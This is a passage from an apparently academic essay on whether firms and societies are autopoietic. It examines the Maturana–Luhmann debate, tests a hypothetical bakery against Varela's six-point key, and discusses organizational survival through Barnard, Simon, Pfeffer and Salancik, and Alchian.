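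Luhmann's network therefore does not produce itself. Maturana made a similar point about a computer model of self-production he had once built. The program moves the elements around on the screen as a puppeteer moves puppets, whereas molecules, given energy, move by themselves. On this view, Luhmann's communications do not move by themselves either. A network of messages between AI agents would depend on the agents in the same way.

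A system that produces itself "without help" can still take in supplies from outside, as a cell takes in food. Maturana's point is better put as one about what does the producing. When a cell repairs its membrane, the enzymes that do the work are themselves molecules, and the cell's own metabolism made them. When the bakery assistant tells a customer that the rye bread is sold out, she produces the remark, but she is neither a remark nor a product of earlier remarks.

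Maturana had also rejected the possibility that he and Varela once left open. In a 1994 preface quoted by Becerra and Giordano, he wrote that social systems could not be self-producing in a space of communications either, because the components of any system in such a space would be communications and not living beings. This argument is weak by itself because it restates Luhmann's own claim that the components are communications.

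The argument that societies need people is stronger, and Luhmann answers it by distinguishing a society's operations from their causes. In his view, people may help cause every communication, but only communications can be the society's operations.

This reply makes Luhmann's theory consistent, but it loses much of what made the comparison with cells interesting. A game of chess by mail is closed in roughly Luhmann's sense. Only a move can answer a move, each move is possible only because of the earlier ones, and neither player's thoughts appear on the board unless they become moves. But to explain why the game has gone on for two years, we have to look at the players, who enjoy it or hate to lose. If they both get bored, the game stops, because nothing in the sequence of moves keeps it going.

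A defender of self-producing societies might answer that people are not entirely outside help, because they learn to talk, and to want many of the things they want, by growing up among other people who talk. The defender could therefore count people, as well as what they say to each other, as part of the network. This would meet Maturana's objection by rejecting its premise that people stand outside the network, but it would also mean giving up Luhmann's theory, which shares that premise.

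### What Maturana counted as a society

Maturana set out his own theory of society in the essay "Man and Society" and in his introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, both published in 1980. He defined a social system as a collection of living systems that interact in the course of keeping themselves alive, and whose interactions form the medium in which they do so. A family that farms, cooks and eats together meets this definition, because the things its members do to live make up the family, and the family is also where they do them.

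Whitaker (1994), in *The Observer #9*, stresses that Maturana starts from the participants rather than from society as a whole. "Man and Society" still describes a social system as fairly robust. Particular members can come and go, and the system works like a homeostat that keeps its defining relations constant. This is surprisingly close to Beer's description of a self-producing system as a homeostat whose critical variable is its own organizational pattern. Maturana accepted that a society conserves its pattern while its members change, but he denied that it makes those members.

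Maturana also denied that everyone who keeps an institution going belongs to it. In his view, when people take part in a social system in a way that does not involve their own self-production, the system uses them and they are not its members. If they cannot leave because their lives depend on staying, he called this "social abuse". He had wage labor in mind. In a passage that Whitaker quotes from "Man and Society", he said that a worker in a capitalist economy is not a member of the productive society in which he earns his living, and only works for it.

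Ana, the baker hired in the spring, buys her food with her wages, so in one sense the bakery helps keep her alive. But the bakery needs rolls from her, and a machine that made equally good ones would do as well. If that is their whole relation, she is not a member of the bakery in Maturana's sense. A firm made up entirely of such relations is not a social system by his definition, though it might be a system of another kind. His definition is therefore less help than one might expect in deciding whether firms maintain themselves, because it would exclude many of them before that question came up.

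Maturana believed that love holds human societies together, and by love he meant seeing another person as a partner in living. According to Becerra and Giordano, he recognized that people also coordinate their behavior through competition, obedience and war, but he refused to call these relations social. He wrote that people are social beings only while they accept one another.

In *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987), Maturana and Varela compared organisms and societies in a different way. By then they distinguished three levels: cells, organisms made of cells, and groups of organisms such as insect colonies and hunting packs. Organisms and human societies both consist of living parts, but the members of a human society keep far more independence than the cells of an organism. A liver cell cannot leave its body or belong to a second one, whereas a person can belong to a family, a choir and a trade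 union at once. People live in language as well as in their bodies, so a society has to allow for both.

Whitaker regards this as a compromise between Maturana and Varela. It lets them measure how closely a society resembles an organism without deciding whether it is self-producing. A firm that houses its workers, pays them in vouchers for its own shop and keeps their passports would be closer to an organism than one whose staff can leave with a month's notice. On this view, a closer resemblance to an organism is bad for the people in a firm and does not make the firm more successful.

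### What the concept hides

Maturana told Pörksen about a conference at the London School of Economics where participants spent three days discussing whether social systems are self-producing. When they asked him for closing words, he said he was left wondering which features of a social system justified the topic. He compared the situation to asking whether a house is self-producing. Anyone who starts with that question, he argued, will look at the house with the features of self-production in mind. He thought it better to find out first what makes something a house, and then see whether the concept fits.

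Maturana had said much the same to Luhmann when he was a visiting professor in Bielefeld. By his own account, he thanked Luhmann for making him famous in Germany but disagreed with how Luhmann used his ideas. He suggested starting with the characteristics of the social, since people had thought about society long before anyone thought about self-production. He also did not accept Luhmann's explanation that he left people out because he thought it impossible to make universal statements if one spoke of them.

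Later in the interview, Maturana criticized New Age writers such as Fritjof Capra, who he thought had made systems and networks into objects of worship. He gave the example of a couple kissing outside the window. It is correct to say that hormones and neurotransmitters play a part, or that systemic processes are going on, but neither description captures the love between them. The example also fits his complaint about Luhmann, since a description can be accurate and still hide the relations between people that make something social.

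Luhmann had already conceded that self-production by itself explains nothing empirical, in biology or in sociology, so he could correctly answer that it isn't a bad explanation because it isn't an explanation at all. But a concept can direct attention even if it explains nothing, so this answer doesn't quite meet the objection. A better reply is that starting with people also has blind spots. It is not clear whether the component would be a person's body or mind, and it is hard to get from a set of individuals to an account of how a court works. Luhmann thought that Maturana's definition reduced social systems to a mere collection of living things, and he added an exclamation mark after "collection" when he quoted it.

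The dispute came up again in 2015 in the journal *Constructivist Foundations*. Cadenas and Arnold (2015), in *The Autopoiesis of Social Systems and its Criticisms*, argued that extending autopoiesis beyond biology is legitimate and useful for research across disciplines. Maturana (2015), one of several commentators, proposed in *What Is Sociology?* that sociology should ask how people come to leave the social way of living in which humanity began. He added that if he were a sociologist, he would want to know how people could overcome their addiction to being served and recover the pleasure of mutual respect.

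Cadenas and Arnold answered that Maturana's concept of the social is too narrow. If only care, collaboration, honesty and fairness are social, much of what social scientists have always studied falls outside their subject. Such a concept could support an ethics of the good society, but not a general theory of society. They seem to be right, because armies, cartels and loveless marriages all need explaining, and saying that they aren't social doesn't help explain them. Maturana's concept also weakens his own objection to Luhmann. He accused Luhmann of choosing a concept that hides part of social life, but his own concept does the same by definition.

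Other commentators questioned the purpose of extending the concept. In *Missing*, Stewart (2015) argued that it is the wrong tool for studying human societies because it misses important aspects of them, and that using it this way damages the concept. In *Does Social Systems Theory Need a General Theory of Autopoiesis?*, King (2015) found it unclear which concept Cadenas and Arnold wanted to extend, or why it had to be this one. Zeleny (2015), in *Autopoiesis Applies to Social Systems Only*, went to the opposite extreme and described every organism as a society of interacting components. Cadenas and Arnold answered the charge that they had departed from the original definition by arguing that science often grows by unorthodox borrowing, and that nobody needs permission from a concept's inventors to use it.

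That is a fair answer to anyone who treats the 1970s definition as binding. But King's doubt remains, because what was true of the old concept may not be true of the new one. Even if biologists know that self-producing systems in the original sense decay unless they keep working, we need a separate argument to show that self-producing systems in Luhmann's sense do too.

### Complaint and tyranny

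Maturana raised his moral objection in the same interview. Pörksen suggested that a kind of humility might have led Luhmann to leave people out of his theory, because they are too varied for any description to capture. Maturana thought this possible, but said that even such a theory needs people who can complain about how it describes them. He said that people who cannot complain have the status of slaves, because others make them function whether or not they like what is happening to them. He added that certain firms, communities and countries treat people this way, and that a system that rules out complaint on principle is a tyranny rather than a social system.

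The argument moves rather quickly from a claim about a theory to a claim about a society. Describing people as the environment of society does not stop anyone from complaining. A complaint is a communication, so in Luhmann's theory it takes place inside society, and it often keeps a conversation going. If Ana objects to her Sunday shifts, her objection becomes part of what the bakery has to decide about. If the owner forbids objections, a follower of Luhmann can still describe the change.

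A follower of Luhmann has more trouble saying what is wrong with it. Becerra and Giordano explain that Luhmann treated ideals about society as products of society, which sociologists should describe rather than start from. Maturana wanted a theory that gave a central place to the individual's ability to reflect on a society and reject it. Luhmann thought Maturana wanted this because he could not bear to leave the concrete human being outside the system. He also thought Maturana did not know sociology or linguistics well enough to see how those fields had dealt with the problem. Luhmann may have been right about Maturana's motives, but that doesn't show whether Maturana was right.

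Maturana had made a better version of the argument, one that does not depend on Luhmann, in his introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*. He argued that growing up in a society shapes people to behave in ways that confirm it. Over time, the relations that make the society stable become fixed, whether or not they improve its members' lives. A human society therefore drifts toward totalitarianism unless people who can look at it as if from outside make an ethical choice to take another course. He expected such people to be unwelcome, and remarked that an observer is always potentially antisocial.

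As a prediction, this is much too strong, since he offers no historical evidence and plenty of societies have become freer. But the distinction behind it is sound. What keeps a group stable can differ from what is good for its members, so a process that selects for stability does not necessarily select for the members' welfare.

### Which objections survive a change of word

If Luhmann had called societies "self-continuing" rather than "self-producing", Varela could not have accused him of an abuse of language, and it would not matter that social interactions do not manufacture people. Varela came close to suggesting this himself when he offered autonomy as a substitute. Giving up self-production also matters less to the question of norms than it seems to. The argument that a bacterium has a norm of its own relied on closure, precariousness and adaptivity, and Barandiaran and colleagues deliberately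 left metabolism out of their definition of an agent. A firm that does not make its own employees could therefore meet that definition in principle.

Calling the firm an autonomous system would not solve the boundary problem, because an autonomous system also has to mark itself off. We would still not know whether the firm draws its own boundary or whether lawyers, accountants and sociologists draw it.

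Maturana's complaint that the concept hides what is social would still hold, but only as advice about method. It applies to any general term that theorists bring to a subject from outside, and a description can leave out something important and still be true.

The objection that communications need people holds up best, and it bears most directly on whether firms have norms. The owner, Ana, and the assistant make the bakery's decisions, whatever we call the chain those decisions form, and all three have their own reasons to want the bakery open. Anyone who says that the bakery itself needs customers therefore has to show that this means more than that these three people need them.

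## Whether a firm produces its own parts and boundary

Long before the dispute with Luhmann, Maturana and Varela published a test for self-production that is short enough to apply to a firm such as a bakery. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, described a small computer model of a self-producing system and gave a six-point key for recognizing others. An observer works through six questions in order and stops at the first "no". Whitaker (2001), in *Autopoiesis Checklist*, considered the key the most concise statement of the criteria in the core literature, though he did not find the criteria clear.

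### The six-point key

In plain words, and with a cell as the example, the questions are as follows.

1. *Can one tell where the unit stops and its surroundings begin?* If not, there is nothing to describe.
2. *Does the unit have parts?* If not, it is an unanalyzable whole.
3. *Do the relations between the parts determine how they interact and change?* A dried-out heap of a cell's molecules contains the right parts, but not in the right relations.
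4. *Do the parts at the boundary form it through their own relations with one another?* The fatty molecules in a membrane line up because of their own chemistry. If an observer has to draw the line, the unit fails, because "you are determining its boundaries, not the unity itself".
5. *Do the unit's parts produce the parts of the boundary?* They may do so by changing parts they made earlier, or by changing or joining materials that come in from outside.
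6. *Do the unit's parts produce all its other parts in the same way?*

The last question has conflicting criteria for "yes" and "no". The "yes" criterion allows some parts that nothing in the unit produces, as long as producing other parts permanently requires them, while the "no" criterion disqualifies any unit with an unproduced part. Varela and his coauthors must have meant the lenient criterion, since their own model would fail the strict one. In that model, a catalyst turns loose particles into links, the links bond into a closed chain around the catalyst, and new links fill the gaps when old ones decay. Nothing in the model makes the catalyst, just as a real cell doesn't make the magnesium it needs to build proteins.

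The result for the bakery depends on what we take its parts to be.

| Step | Employees as parts | Decisions as parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifiable boundary | Yes, the payroll | Mostly: ordering flour is the bakery's decision, accepting the order is the mill's |
| 2. Parts | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Relations matter | Yes: the assistant can sell only what the bakers have baked | Yes: hiring Ana follows from the decision to open on Sundays |
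| 4. Parts form the boundary | Doubtful | Partly |
| 5. Parts produce the boundary | No | Only in Luhmann's weak sense of "produce" |
| 6. Parts produce the rest | No | Only in Luhmann's weak sense |

### Employees as the parts

No employee of the bakery acts as a membrane. The assistant meets most of the outsiders, but she doesn't hold the staff together, and the shop's walls don't count because they aren't employees. Ana belongs to the staff because she has a contract that a court would enforce. A defender could reply that colleagues also distinguish staff from outsiders, since they let Ana behind the counter and stop a customer who goes there. That might earn a partial pass at step 4, but the reading fails at step 5 because the staff did not produce one another.

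In *Autopoietic organization of firm*, Radosavljevic (2001) nevertheless took employees as the parts and concluded that firms produce themselves. He was writing about construction companies, which he thought adapted too slowly to changes in their markets and projects. His main argument is that a firm cannot exist without its employees, who need its wages to live. He also describes how a firm shapes its members. Newcomers have to accept the relations they find there, and people who behave differently either change those relations or drop out.

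All of this may be true of building firms, but parts can depend on each other without producing each other. A wage, for example, helps to keep a bricklayer alive but doesn't produce the bricklayer. Radosavljevic also shifts between describing firms as they are and as they should be. He first proposes that every firm is a living social system, but later holds that self-producing firms have no hierarchy and welcome dissent, which would exclude most of the companies he was writing about.

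The German sociologist Peter Hejl drew the opposite conclusion in *Towards a Theory of Social Systems* (1984). Whitaker reports that Hejl gave three reasons why social systems do not maintain themselves as organisms do. Social systems do not directly generate their members, and those members can belong to several systems at once or leave altogether.

The first reason is the failure at steps 5 and 6. The other two are weaker than they look, because nothing in the key rules out overlap or exit. Molecules leave cells all the time, and the cells still produce themselves. If Ana sings in a choir, it may be unclear how much of her is part of the bakery, which is a problem for step 4, but her singing doesn't affect what the bakery produces. Exit matters more for precariousness. Whitaker points out that people can leave a social system without dying, so Ana usually doesn't run down when the bakery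 closes.

Hejl still regarded a firm as more than a crowd. He distinguished systems whose parts produce one another from systems that only organize the states of their parts, as a brain organizes the activity of its neurons without physically maintaining them. Social systems are more like the brain, but he thought the comparison could not be literal because people can belong to several social systems at once and can leave them. He therefore coined the term "syn-referential" for a system of living beings who have come to share certain cognitive states and who influence one another with respect to those states. They are parts of the system only to the extent that they do this. Ana is part of the bakery while she explains to the assistant why the sourdough will be late, but not while she is at choir practice. Hejl allowed that such a system can be operationally closed.

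### Decisions as the parts

Luhmann treats decisions as the elements of an organization, which helps explain how an organization can set its own boundary. Later decisions determine which earlier ones belong to it, so nobody outside has to. Suppose the assistant promises a customer a wedding cake for Saturday. If the owner tells Ana to bake it, the promise becomes one of the bakery's decisions. If the owner calls the customer to explain that the assistant had no authority to promise anything, the promise does not become one, or at least the bakery now has a different decision to defend. Opazo and Rodriguez examine this role of communications and decisions in identifying an organization's limits in *Rethinking Organizational Boundaries via Luhmann's Theory of Organized Systems*.

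But the customer can still sue, and a judge may hold the bakery to the promise whatever the owner decided. A membrane also depends on its surroundings, since fatty molecules line up only in water, but water does not determine case by case which molecules belong to the cell. Decisions therefore partly pass step 4, so they do better than employees.

Ana's hiring closely fits the wording of step 5. The decision to look for a second baker is a part the bakery already had, the two applications are material from outside, and the decision to hire her draws on both. But the owner did the hiring. The bakery passes steps 5 and 6 if "produce" has Luhmann's meaning, that new elements draw on earlier ones, but it fails at step 5 if "produce" means what an enzyme does.

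Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, defend the stricter meaning. They argue that self-production involves intrinsic instability and can occur only in a domain whose elements transform one another as molecules do. Decisions don't work this way. When the owner acts on the decision to open on Sundays, the decision doesn't turn into anything else, and others can still cite it.

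Radosavljevic (2008), in *Autopoiesis vs. social autopoiesis*, applied the six-point key to firms and again answered yes, but with different parts. He now located the firm in a space of communication and took its parts to be the employees' "firm-specific communicative sub-domains". Ana, for example, has learned which oven runs hot, what her colleagues mean by "the Tuesday order" and whom to ask when it changes. She acquired this knowledge by working with the others, and most of it will be useless to her elsewhere. The bakery can far more plausibly be said to have produced this knowledge than to have produced Ana, and the knowledge, unlike Ana herself, is not also part of her choir.

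This is the most plausible published argument that a firm produces its own parts and boundary. But Ana's brain still has to do the learning, and Radosavljevic holds that the firm's social self-production is inseparable from the bodily self-production of its employees. He could appeal to the lenient version of step 6 and treat people as catalysts, which the network needs but does not make. The comparison is fairly close, since the chain of links in the 1974 model keeps the catalyst in place, and contracts and wages keep Ana near the ovens at the bakery. But if people may count as catalysts, any club that keeps minutes and admits members by vote also passes, so we learn little about firms in particular.

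John Mingers, a British systems theorist, returned to the question several times. In *Can Social Systems be Autopoietic?*, Mingers (2002) examined Luhmann's theory and asked whether social systems meet the original definition of autopoiesis and, if not, whether a weaker version might suit them. In a second paper with the same title, Mingers (2004) considered the social theories of Anthony Giddens and Roy Bhaskar, who both hold that people act within social structures and that their actions maintain or change those structures.

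Their approach suggests a third set of parts. The bakery's half-price rule lasts because the assistant keeps applying it, and she applies it because it is the rule. This process is circular, and it includes the person who does the work. But it only keeps the same rule in force each evening, whereas a cell makes new molecules to replace the ones it has lost, so "self-maintaining" describes the process better than "self-producing". In *Systems Thinking, Critical Realism and Philosophy*, Mingers (2014) later discussed organizational closure, the weaker condition, as a way for a system to set its own boundary.

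### Survival, society and loss of control

Several writers have said that firms produce their own parts and boundary, but without publishing a point-by-point check against the criteria for autopoiesis. Mingers (1995), in *Autopoietic Organizations and Social Systems*, explains that the idea attracts them because clubs and businesses seem autonomous and keep their identity while their members and structure change. Beer relied on this observation. In his preface to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, he says that he once read the whole book only to check institutions against its criteria, point by point, but he gives only the result.

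Beer gives three reasons why any cohesive institution produces itself: it survives, its way of surviving meets the criteria, and it may change its whole appearance and apparent purpose while surviving. The first and third are also true of a language, which can outlast all its speakers and lose most of its words, and of a well-maintained car that its owner turns into a chicken coop. Only the second reason bears on the test, and Beer assumes it when he needed to show it.

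Maturana and Varela had made self-production sufficient for life, so he concluded that self-producing institutions must be alive, and accepted that this might sound odd. He cared less about the word "alive" than about the claim that an institution has an identity of its own and is more than a chance collection of interested parties. One can accept that claim without accepting his argument from self-production, since a string quartet is more than a chance collection of four musicians even though it doesn't produce musicians.

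In *Autopoiesis Applies to Social Systems Only*, Zeleny answers yes for a different reason. He wanted to move the discussion from labels to physical components that act, at every scale from the inside of a cell to human society. He argued that organisms are societies of such components, so all self-production is social, and suggested that later scientists might drop the word "social" as redundant. But even if every self-producing organism is a society, it doesn't follow that every society is self-producing.

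The cyberneticist F. F. Robb proposed a more worrying version in *The realisation of supra-human processes* (1989). He thought that institutions, as they grew and as information technology connected them, could give rise to self-producing systems of a higher order. Humans and their organizations would be components of these systems and, in principle, unable to control them. People had assumed instead that an organization collapses when they lose control of it, perhaps damaging others connected to it. Robb traced this assumption to the belief that human processes stand above the organization and govern it.

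Robb's possibility deserves attention, but lack of control is poor evidence for self-production. No driver controls a traffic jam, yet the jam makes neither cars nor drivers. A laboratory technician has almost complete control over a dish of yeast, and the yeast cells still produce themselves. To establish that a network of companies had become self-producing, Robb would need to show that it passes steps 4 to 6. A network that fails all three steps could still escape its members' control and cause all the harm he feared.

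### Four harder cases

The bakery hires people who already know how to bake. Some firms do more of the work themselves, and others do almost none.

**A firm that trains all its staff.** Step 5 allows a unit to produce parts by transforming material that enters from outside. A bakery that hires only school leavers and teaches them everything about bread seems to do this. The school leavers existed beforehand, but so did the carbon atoms that a cell builds into the fat in its membrane. If the parts of a cell are molecules rather than atoms, the parts of a bakery may be bakers rather than human beings.

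This is the best case for employees as parts, and it shows that the objection "firms don't make people" is too quick. But the comparison leaves out how the transformation happens. A cell's enzymes rearrange atoms that contribute only their chemistry, whereas an apprentice has to pay attention, practice and remember, and one who doesn't care to learn will not become a baker however good the teaching is. The bakery and the apprentice therefore produce the baker together. This bakery does more to produce its parts than an ordinary bakery does, but still less than the key requires.

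When a couple's children take over the family bakery, members of the firm have produced its next members. But they did so as parents, not by mixing dough or serving customers, so, as Varela remarked of herds, the reproduction is incidental to the relations that make the group what it is. The firm also has to bring in spouses from outside in every generation, and it cannot make a child stay who prefers another career. The family comes closer to producing itself than the firm does, and the bakery is one of the ways the family feeds itself.

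Suppose the bakery becomes a franchise of a national chain. The chain supplies the recipes, frozen dough, staff manual and sign, and it can take the sign away. Most of the premises for the outlet's decisions now come from outside it. If a firm's parts are its decisions, the chain as a whole is a better candidate for self-production than the outlet. Yet the outlet has its own owner, who bears its losses and can go bankrupt while the chain prospers.

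Beer's answer to cases like this was that self-producing institutions sit inside larger ones, which wrongly treat them as mere components. Cells in a body are also nested, but each builds its own membrane, whereas the outlet's territory and its right to use the name come from a contract that the chain's lawyers wrote. The unit that comes closest to producing its own parts is therefore not the unit that can fail, which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to derive a firm's norms from its self-production.

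Some shell companies consist of a registered name, a bank account and a director supplied by a law firm. If the parts are employees, such a company fails at step 2 because it has none. It does about as well as the bakery if the parts are decisions, since every year the director approves accounts that continue from the last set and files a return that refers to earlier returns. If Luhmann's weak sense of production is enough, this company also produces itself, though few people attracted to the idea of living firms probably had such a company in mind.

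### A loop of baking, selling and paying

A bakery that fails the six-point key may still be closed and precarious. The argument that a bacterium has its own norm started from those two properties.

Di Paolo and Thompson's test for closure is to stop one process and see what else stops. If the bakers stop baking, the assistant soon has nothing to sell. If she stops selling, the owner runs out of money for wages and flour. If the owner stops paying, the bakers stop coming to work. The chain of dependence leads back to baking, and no step in it produces a person. As long as nobody outside covers the bills, each process runs down without the others, so the loop is precarious.

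The shell company has no such loop. The director files the return because a client pays the law firm, and the filing does not bring in that fee. A shell that paid its fees from interest on its own bank balance would be harder to dismiss. Closure therefore distinguishes two cases that a chain of decisions could not, without claiming that decisions produce other decisions.

It also puts the boundary in an unexpected place. Customers are outside the loop, as the sun is for a plant, because they will buy their bread elsewhere if the bakery closes. Ana is outside it too if she can find another job, but her shifts at this bakery are inside. If the mill sells nearly all its flour to this bakery, and the bakery can't get flour anywhere else, then stopping either one stops the other. The mill's grinding is therefore part of the same loop as the bakery's baking, even though the mill is a separate company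 with a different owner.

A boundary defined by closure doesn't depend on how a lawyer or an accountant groups things, which is what Barandiaran and colleagues wanted for an agent. But it may not coincide with the boundary of the firm. Anyone who argues that a closed and precarious loop has its own norms must accept that those norms may belong to a bakery and a mill together, or to the activities of baking and selling but not the bakers.

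## What it means for a firm to earn its survival

The loop of baking, selling and paying shows which of the bakery's activities depend on one another, but not how much money each must bring in. The bakers can turn up every morning and the assistant can sell every loaf, but the bakery will still close if its prices are too low. Economists and organization theorists have given several accounts of what a firm needs to last. In some, managers notice trouble and respond to it, as a bacterium swims toward sugar, while in others the market removes firms that lose money, whatever anyone inside them notices or intends.

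### What people give and what they get

Chester Barnard, who ran a telephone company in New Jersey, defined an organization in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) as "a system of consciously coordinated activities or forces of two or more persons". By this definition, the bakery includes Ana's work at the ovens but not Ana herself, which is the same boundary that the test for closure gave.

Barnard thought people cooperate because they can't get what they want alone, as Mano (1994) explains in *The Differences between Barnard's and Simon's Concepts of Organization Equilibrium*. Each person gives something up for the organization, and continues only while the satisfactions they receive outweigh the sacrifice. Barnard called these satisfactions inducements, and they can be social as well as material. He called an organization "efficient" if it satisfies its contributors well enough to keep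 itself going, so his use of the word has little to do with low costs.

If everyone has to gain more than they give, the organization needs a surplus to hand out. Some can come from exchange, when each side gives what it values less and receives what it values more. Saturday's leftover pastries are worth almost nothing to the bakery, but the staff like them. Barnard expected exchange to yield little and thought most of the surplus had to come from coordinating people's work. Four people sharing one large oven can bake far more than they could in their own kitchens. He also thought that physical, economic and social benefits have no common measure. Mano infers that managers can judge their success only by whether the whole organization is growing or shrinking, so they need to learn quickly how people inside and outside it are responding.

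Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist, restated Barnard's account in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and developed it with James March in *Organizations* (1958). Simon's version makes the circle explicit, because the organization uses what one group contributes to provide what it offers the others.

| Group | Contributes | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Money | Bread |
| Bakers and assistant | Work | Wages, company, leftover pastries |
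| Mill | Flour | Money |
| Owner | Savings and management | Profit, independence |

The customers' money pays the staff and the mill, and the staff turn the mill's flour into the bread that brings the customers back. This is the loop of mutual support from the closure test, with the added condition that each group takes part only while it gains from doing so. Ana stays only while the bakery is better for her than her next best job, and a customer returns only while the loaf is worth more to her than the four euros she pays for it.

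March and Simon called the balance of contributions and inducements "the conditions of survival of an organization". A set of study notes, *James March and Organization Theory*, also calls this balance "solvency", in a broad sense that covers every kind of inducement, not only money. March and Simon distinguished the point at which an employee starts to voice dissatisfaction from the point at which they leave. Ana might grumble about her Sunday shifts for two years before she quits. Her grumbling warns the owner that the bakery is close to losing a baker, and an owner who forbids complaints loses that warning.

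Mano thinks Simon misread Barnard by describing whether each participant is satisfied and leaving out how the organization creates the benefits it distributes. That seems a little harsh, since Simon did require contributions to be sufficient "in quantity and kind", and Mano himself notes that March and Simon discuss production decisions in other chapters. But a list of who gives and who receives doesn't explain where a surplus comes from. For example, the bakery's table would look the same even if nobody would pay enough for the bread to cover the cost of the flour.

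### Twelve months of cash

Suppose the bakery has 60,000 euros in the bank, monthly costs of 50,000 and monthly revenue of 45,000. If nothing changes, the time until the cash runs out is

$$T=\frac{\text{cash}}{\text{costs}-\text{revenue}}=\frac{60{,}000}{50{,}000-45{,}000}=12 \text{ months}.$$

Suppose also that the bakery sells only four-euro loaves, 11,250 of them a month. The ingredients for each loaf cost one euro, leaving three euros for everything else. Wages come to 20,000 euros a month. In response, the owner could raise the price to 4.40 euros, cut wages by 10 percent, or borrow 30,000 euros at 6 percent a year and repay the whole sum after three years.

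| Change | Monthly shortfall (euros) | Time until the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 12 months |
| Price rise, no lost sales | 500 | 10 years |
| Price rise, sales fall by 10% | 4,325 | Nearly 14 months |
| Price rise, sales fall by 20% | 8,150 | Just over 7 months |
| Wage cut, no lost sales | 3,000 | 20 months |
| Loan | 5,150 | About 17 months |

The price rise gives the bakery more time only if it loses less than about 12 percent of its sales. Similarly, the wage cut saves nothing if sales fall by some 670 loaves a month, or 6 percent, which could happen if the staff work less well or if Ana leaves and her replacement is worse. Each measure gives one group in Simon's loop a worse bargain, and it works only if that group was getting more than it needed to stay.

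The loan doesn't close the gap between costs and revenue, and the interest widens it slightly. When the cash runs out, the bakery will also owe 30,000 euros. The owner could instead spend the borrowed money on an oven that saves 2,000 euros a month in energy. The bakery would then still have its original 60,000 euros, which would cover a monthly shortfall of 3,150 euros for 19 months. Something else would still have to change before that money ran out.

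The bakery is unprofitable throughout these twelve months, but it isn't insolvent, because it pays every bill on time. A firm becomes insolvent when it can't pay a debt that has fallen due. (People also use the word for a firm whose debts exceed everything it owns, which can happen earlier.)

A profitable firm can become insolvent too. Imagine another bakery that breaks even and has 20,000 euros in the bank. A hotel places a standing order worth 15,000 euros a month, and the extra flour and staff cost 11,000. The order earns a profit of 4,000 a month, but the hotel pays three months late. By the end of the second month the bakery has spent 22,000 euros on the order and received nothing. It cannot pay all its bills, although its accounts show a profit of 8,000. A short-term loan would save this bakery but would only delay the failure of one that loses money on its ordinary trade.

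An owner who wants to keep the firm going therefore has to watch both its cash balance and its monthly cash flow, whereas the bacterium steers only by the direction of change. The balance shows how far the firm is from its limit, and the cash flow shows how fast it is moving toward or away from that limit.

### Whoever controls the flour

The twelve-month figure assumes that suppliers and customers will keep behaving as they did last month. *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, centers on the weakness of that assumption. They thought earlier theorists had paid too much attention to how organizations use resources and too little to how they get them. They wrote that the problem comes more from surroundings that are "not dependable" than from dependence itself (passage reproduced on the Chinese book site Douban).

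A firm's surroundings consist largely of other organizations with their own interests. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) summarizes the argument that an organization controlling something vital to a firm has power over it and may constrain what it does. Spending on a resource is a poor guide to this power. The bakery spends a few euros a month on salt and could not make decent bread without it, but every shop sells salt, while only one nearby mill grinds rye. If the mill raises its price by ten cents a loaf, the bakery's monthly shortfall grows by 1,125 euros and its savings last less than ten months instead of twelve. If the mill stops delivering, the bakery may have to close within a week with nearly 60,000 euros still in the bank.

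Pfeffer and Salancik concluded that survival depends on getting and keeping resources, and that managers therefore try to manage whom they depend on. A bakery's owner can buy some flour from a second mill, so that neither mill alone can stop the bakery. She can also buy the mill, or offer the miller a share of the bakery's profits so that he has a reason to keep it open. In describing their book, the Stanford Graduate School of Business also mentions political means. For example, the town's bakers might together ask the council to refuse a permit for a supermarket.

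In all these cases the owner changes the bakery's surroundings without changing the baking. That fits Barandiaran and colleagues' interactional asymmetry condition for agency, since the activity starts with the bakery and alters the conditions under which it operates. Such changes also cost money. A second mill, for example, may charge more, so the owner gives up some of her twelve months to reduce the risk of losing all of them at once.

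If the mill sells nearly all its flour to this bakery, each can ruin the other, so neither can press its advantage very far. Under the closure test, their activities would form a single loop. On Pfeffer and Salancik's account, though, they remain two parties with conflicting interests, because any increase in the price of flour moves money from the bakery to the mill. Mutually dependent parties can still have a good deal of conflict, which makes it hard to treat such a loop as one agent with one set of needs.

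### Survival without foresight

The discussion so far assumes an owner who can read her accounts and knows roughly what to do. The American economist Armen Alchian asked how much of economics would remain without that assumption. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued against the textbook claim that firms maximize profit, because no one facing an uncertain future can follow that rule. Suppose the owner can either start making wedding cakes, which has a higher average profit but a wide range of possible results, or open for longer hours, which has a lower average and a narrow range. The ranges overlap, so neither choice is the one that maximizes profit, although she can still prefer one range to the other.

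In Alchian's view, the market rewards realized positive profit, however the firm came by it. Firms that make profits survive, and firms that make losses disappear. A firm only has to be better than its actual competitors, even if every firm, including itself, could do better.

Alchian illustrated the point with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where traffic will continue, and observers may later praise the surviving travelers for their foresight. If someone moves the gasoline to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveler changes course. Alchian said that in such cases the environment has *adopted* the survivors, and that it would be a mistake to say they had *adapted* to it.

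Long survival is also poor evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its two players are level again. By Alchian's figures, a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand, with heirs taking over. (The usual approximation for the share still playing after $n$ tosses, $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, gives about 80 and 8, but either way some pairs last that long by chance.) A bakery that has lasted a century may have been well run or may have been lucky. We can't tell which without knowing how many bakeries started and what risks they took.

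Alchian started with random choice, then added people who try to make a profit by imitation and by trial and error. Bakers who can't calculate the best price copy the markup of a bakery that is doing well, which explains why so many trades have customary rules that nobody can justify. Some copy badly and find something better by accident. Changing conditions limit how well trial and error works. If a baker raises her price in the month when the bakery across the street closes, she can't tell which change affected her sales.

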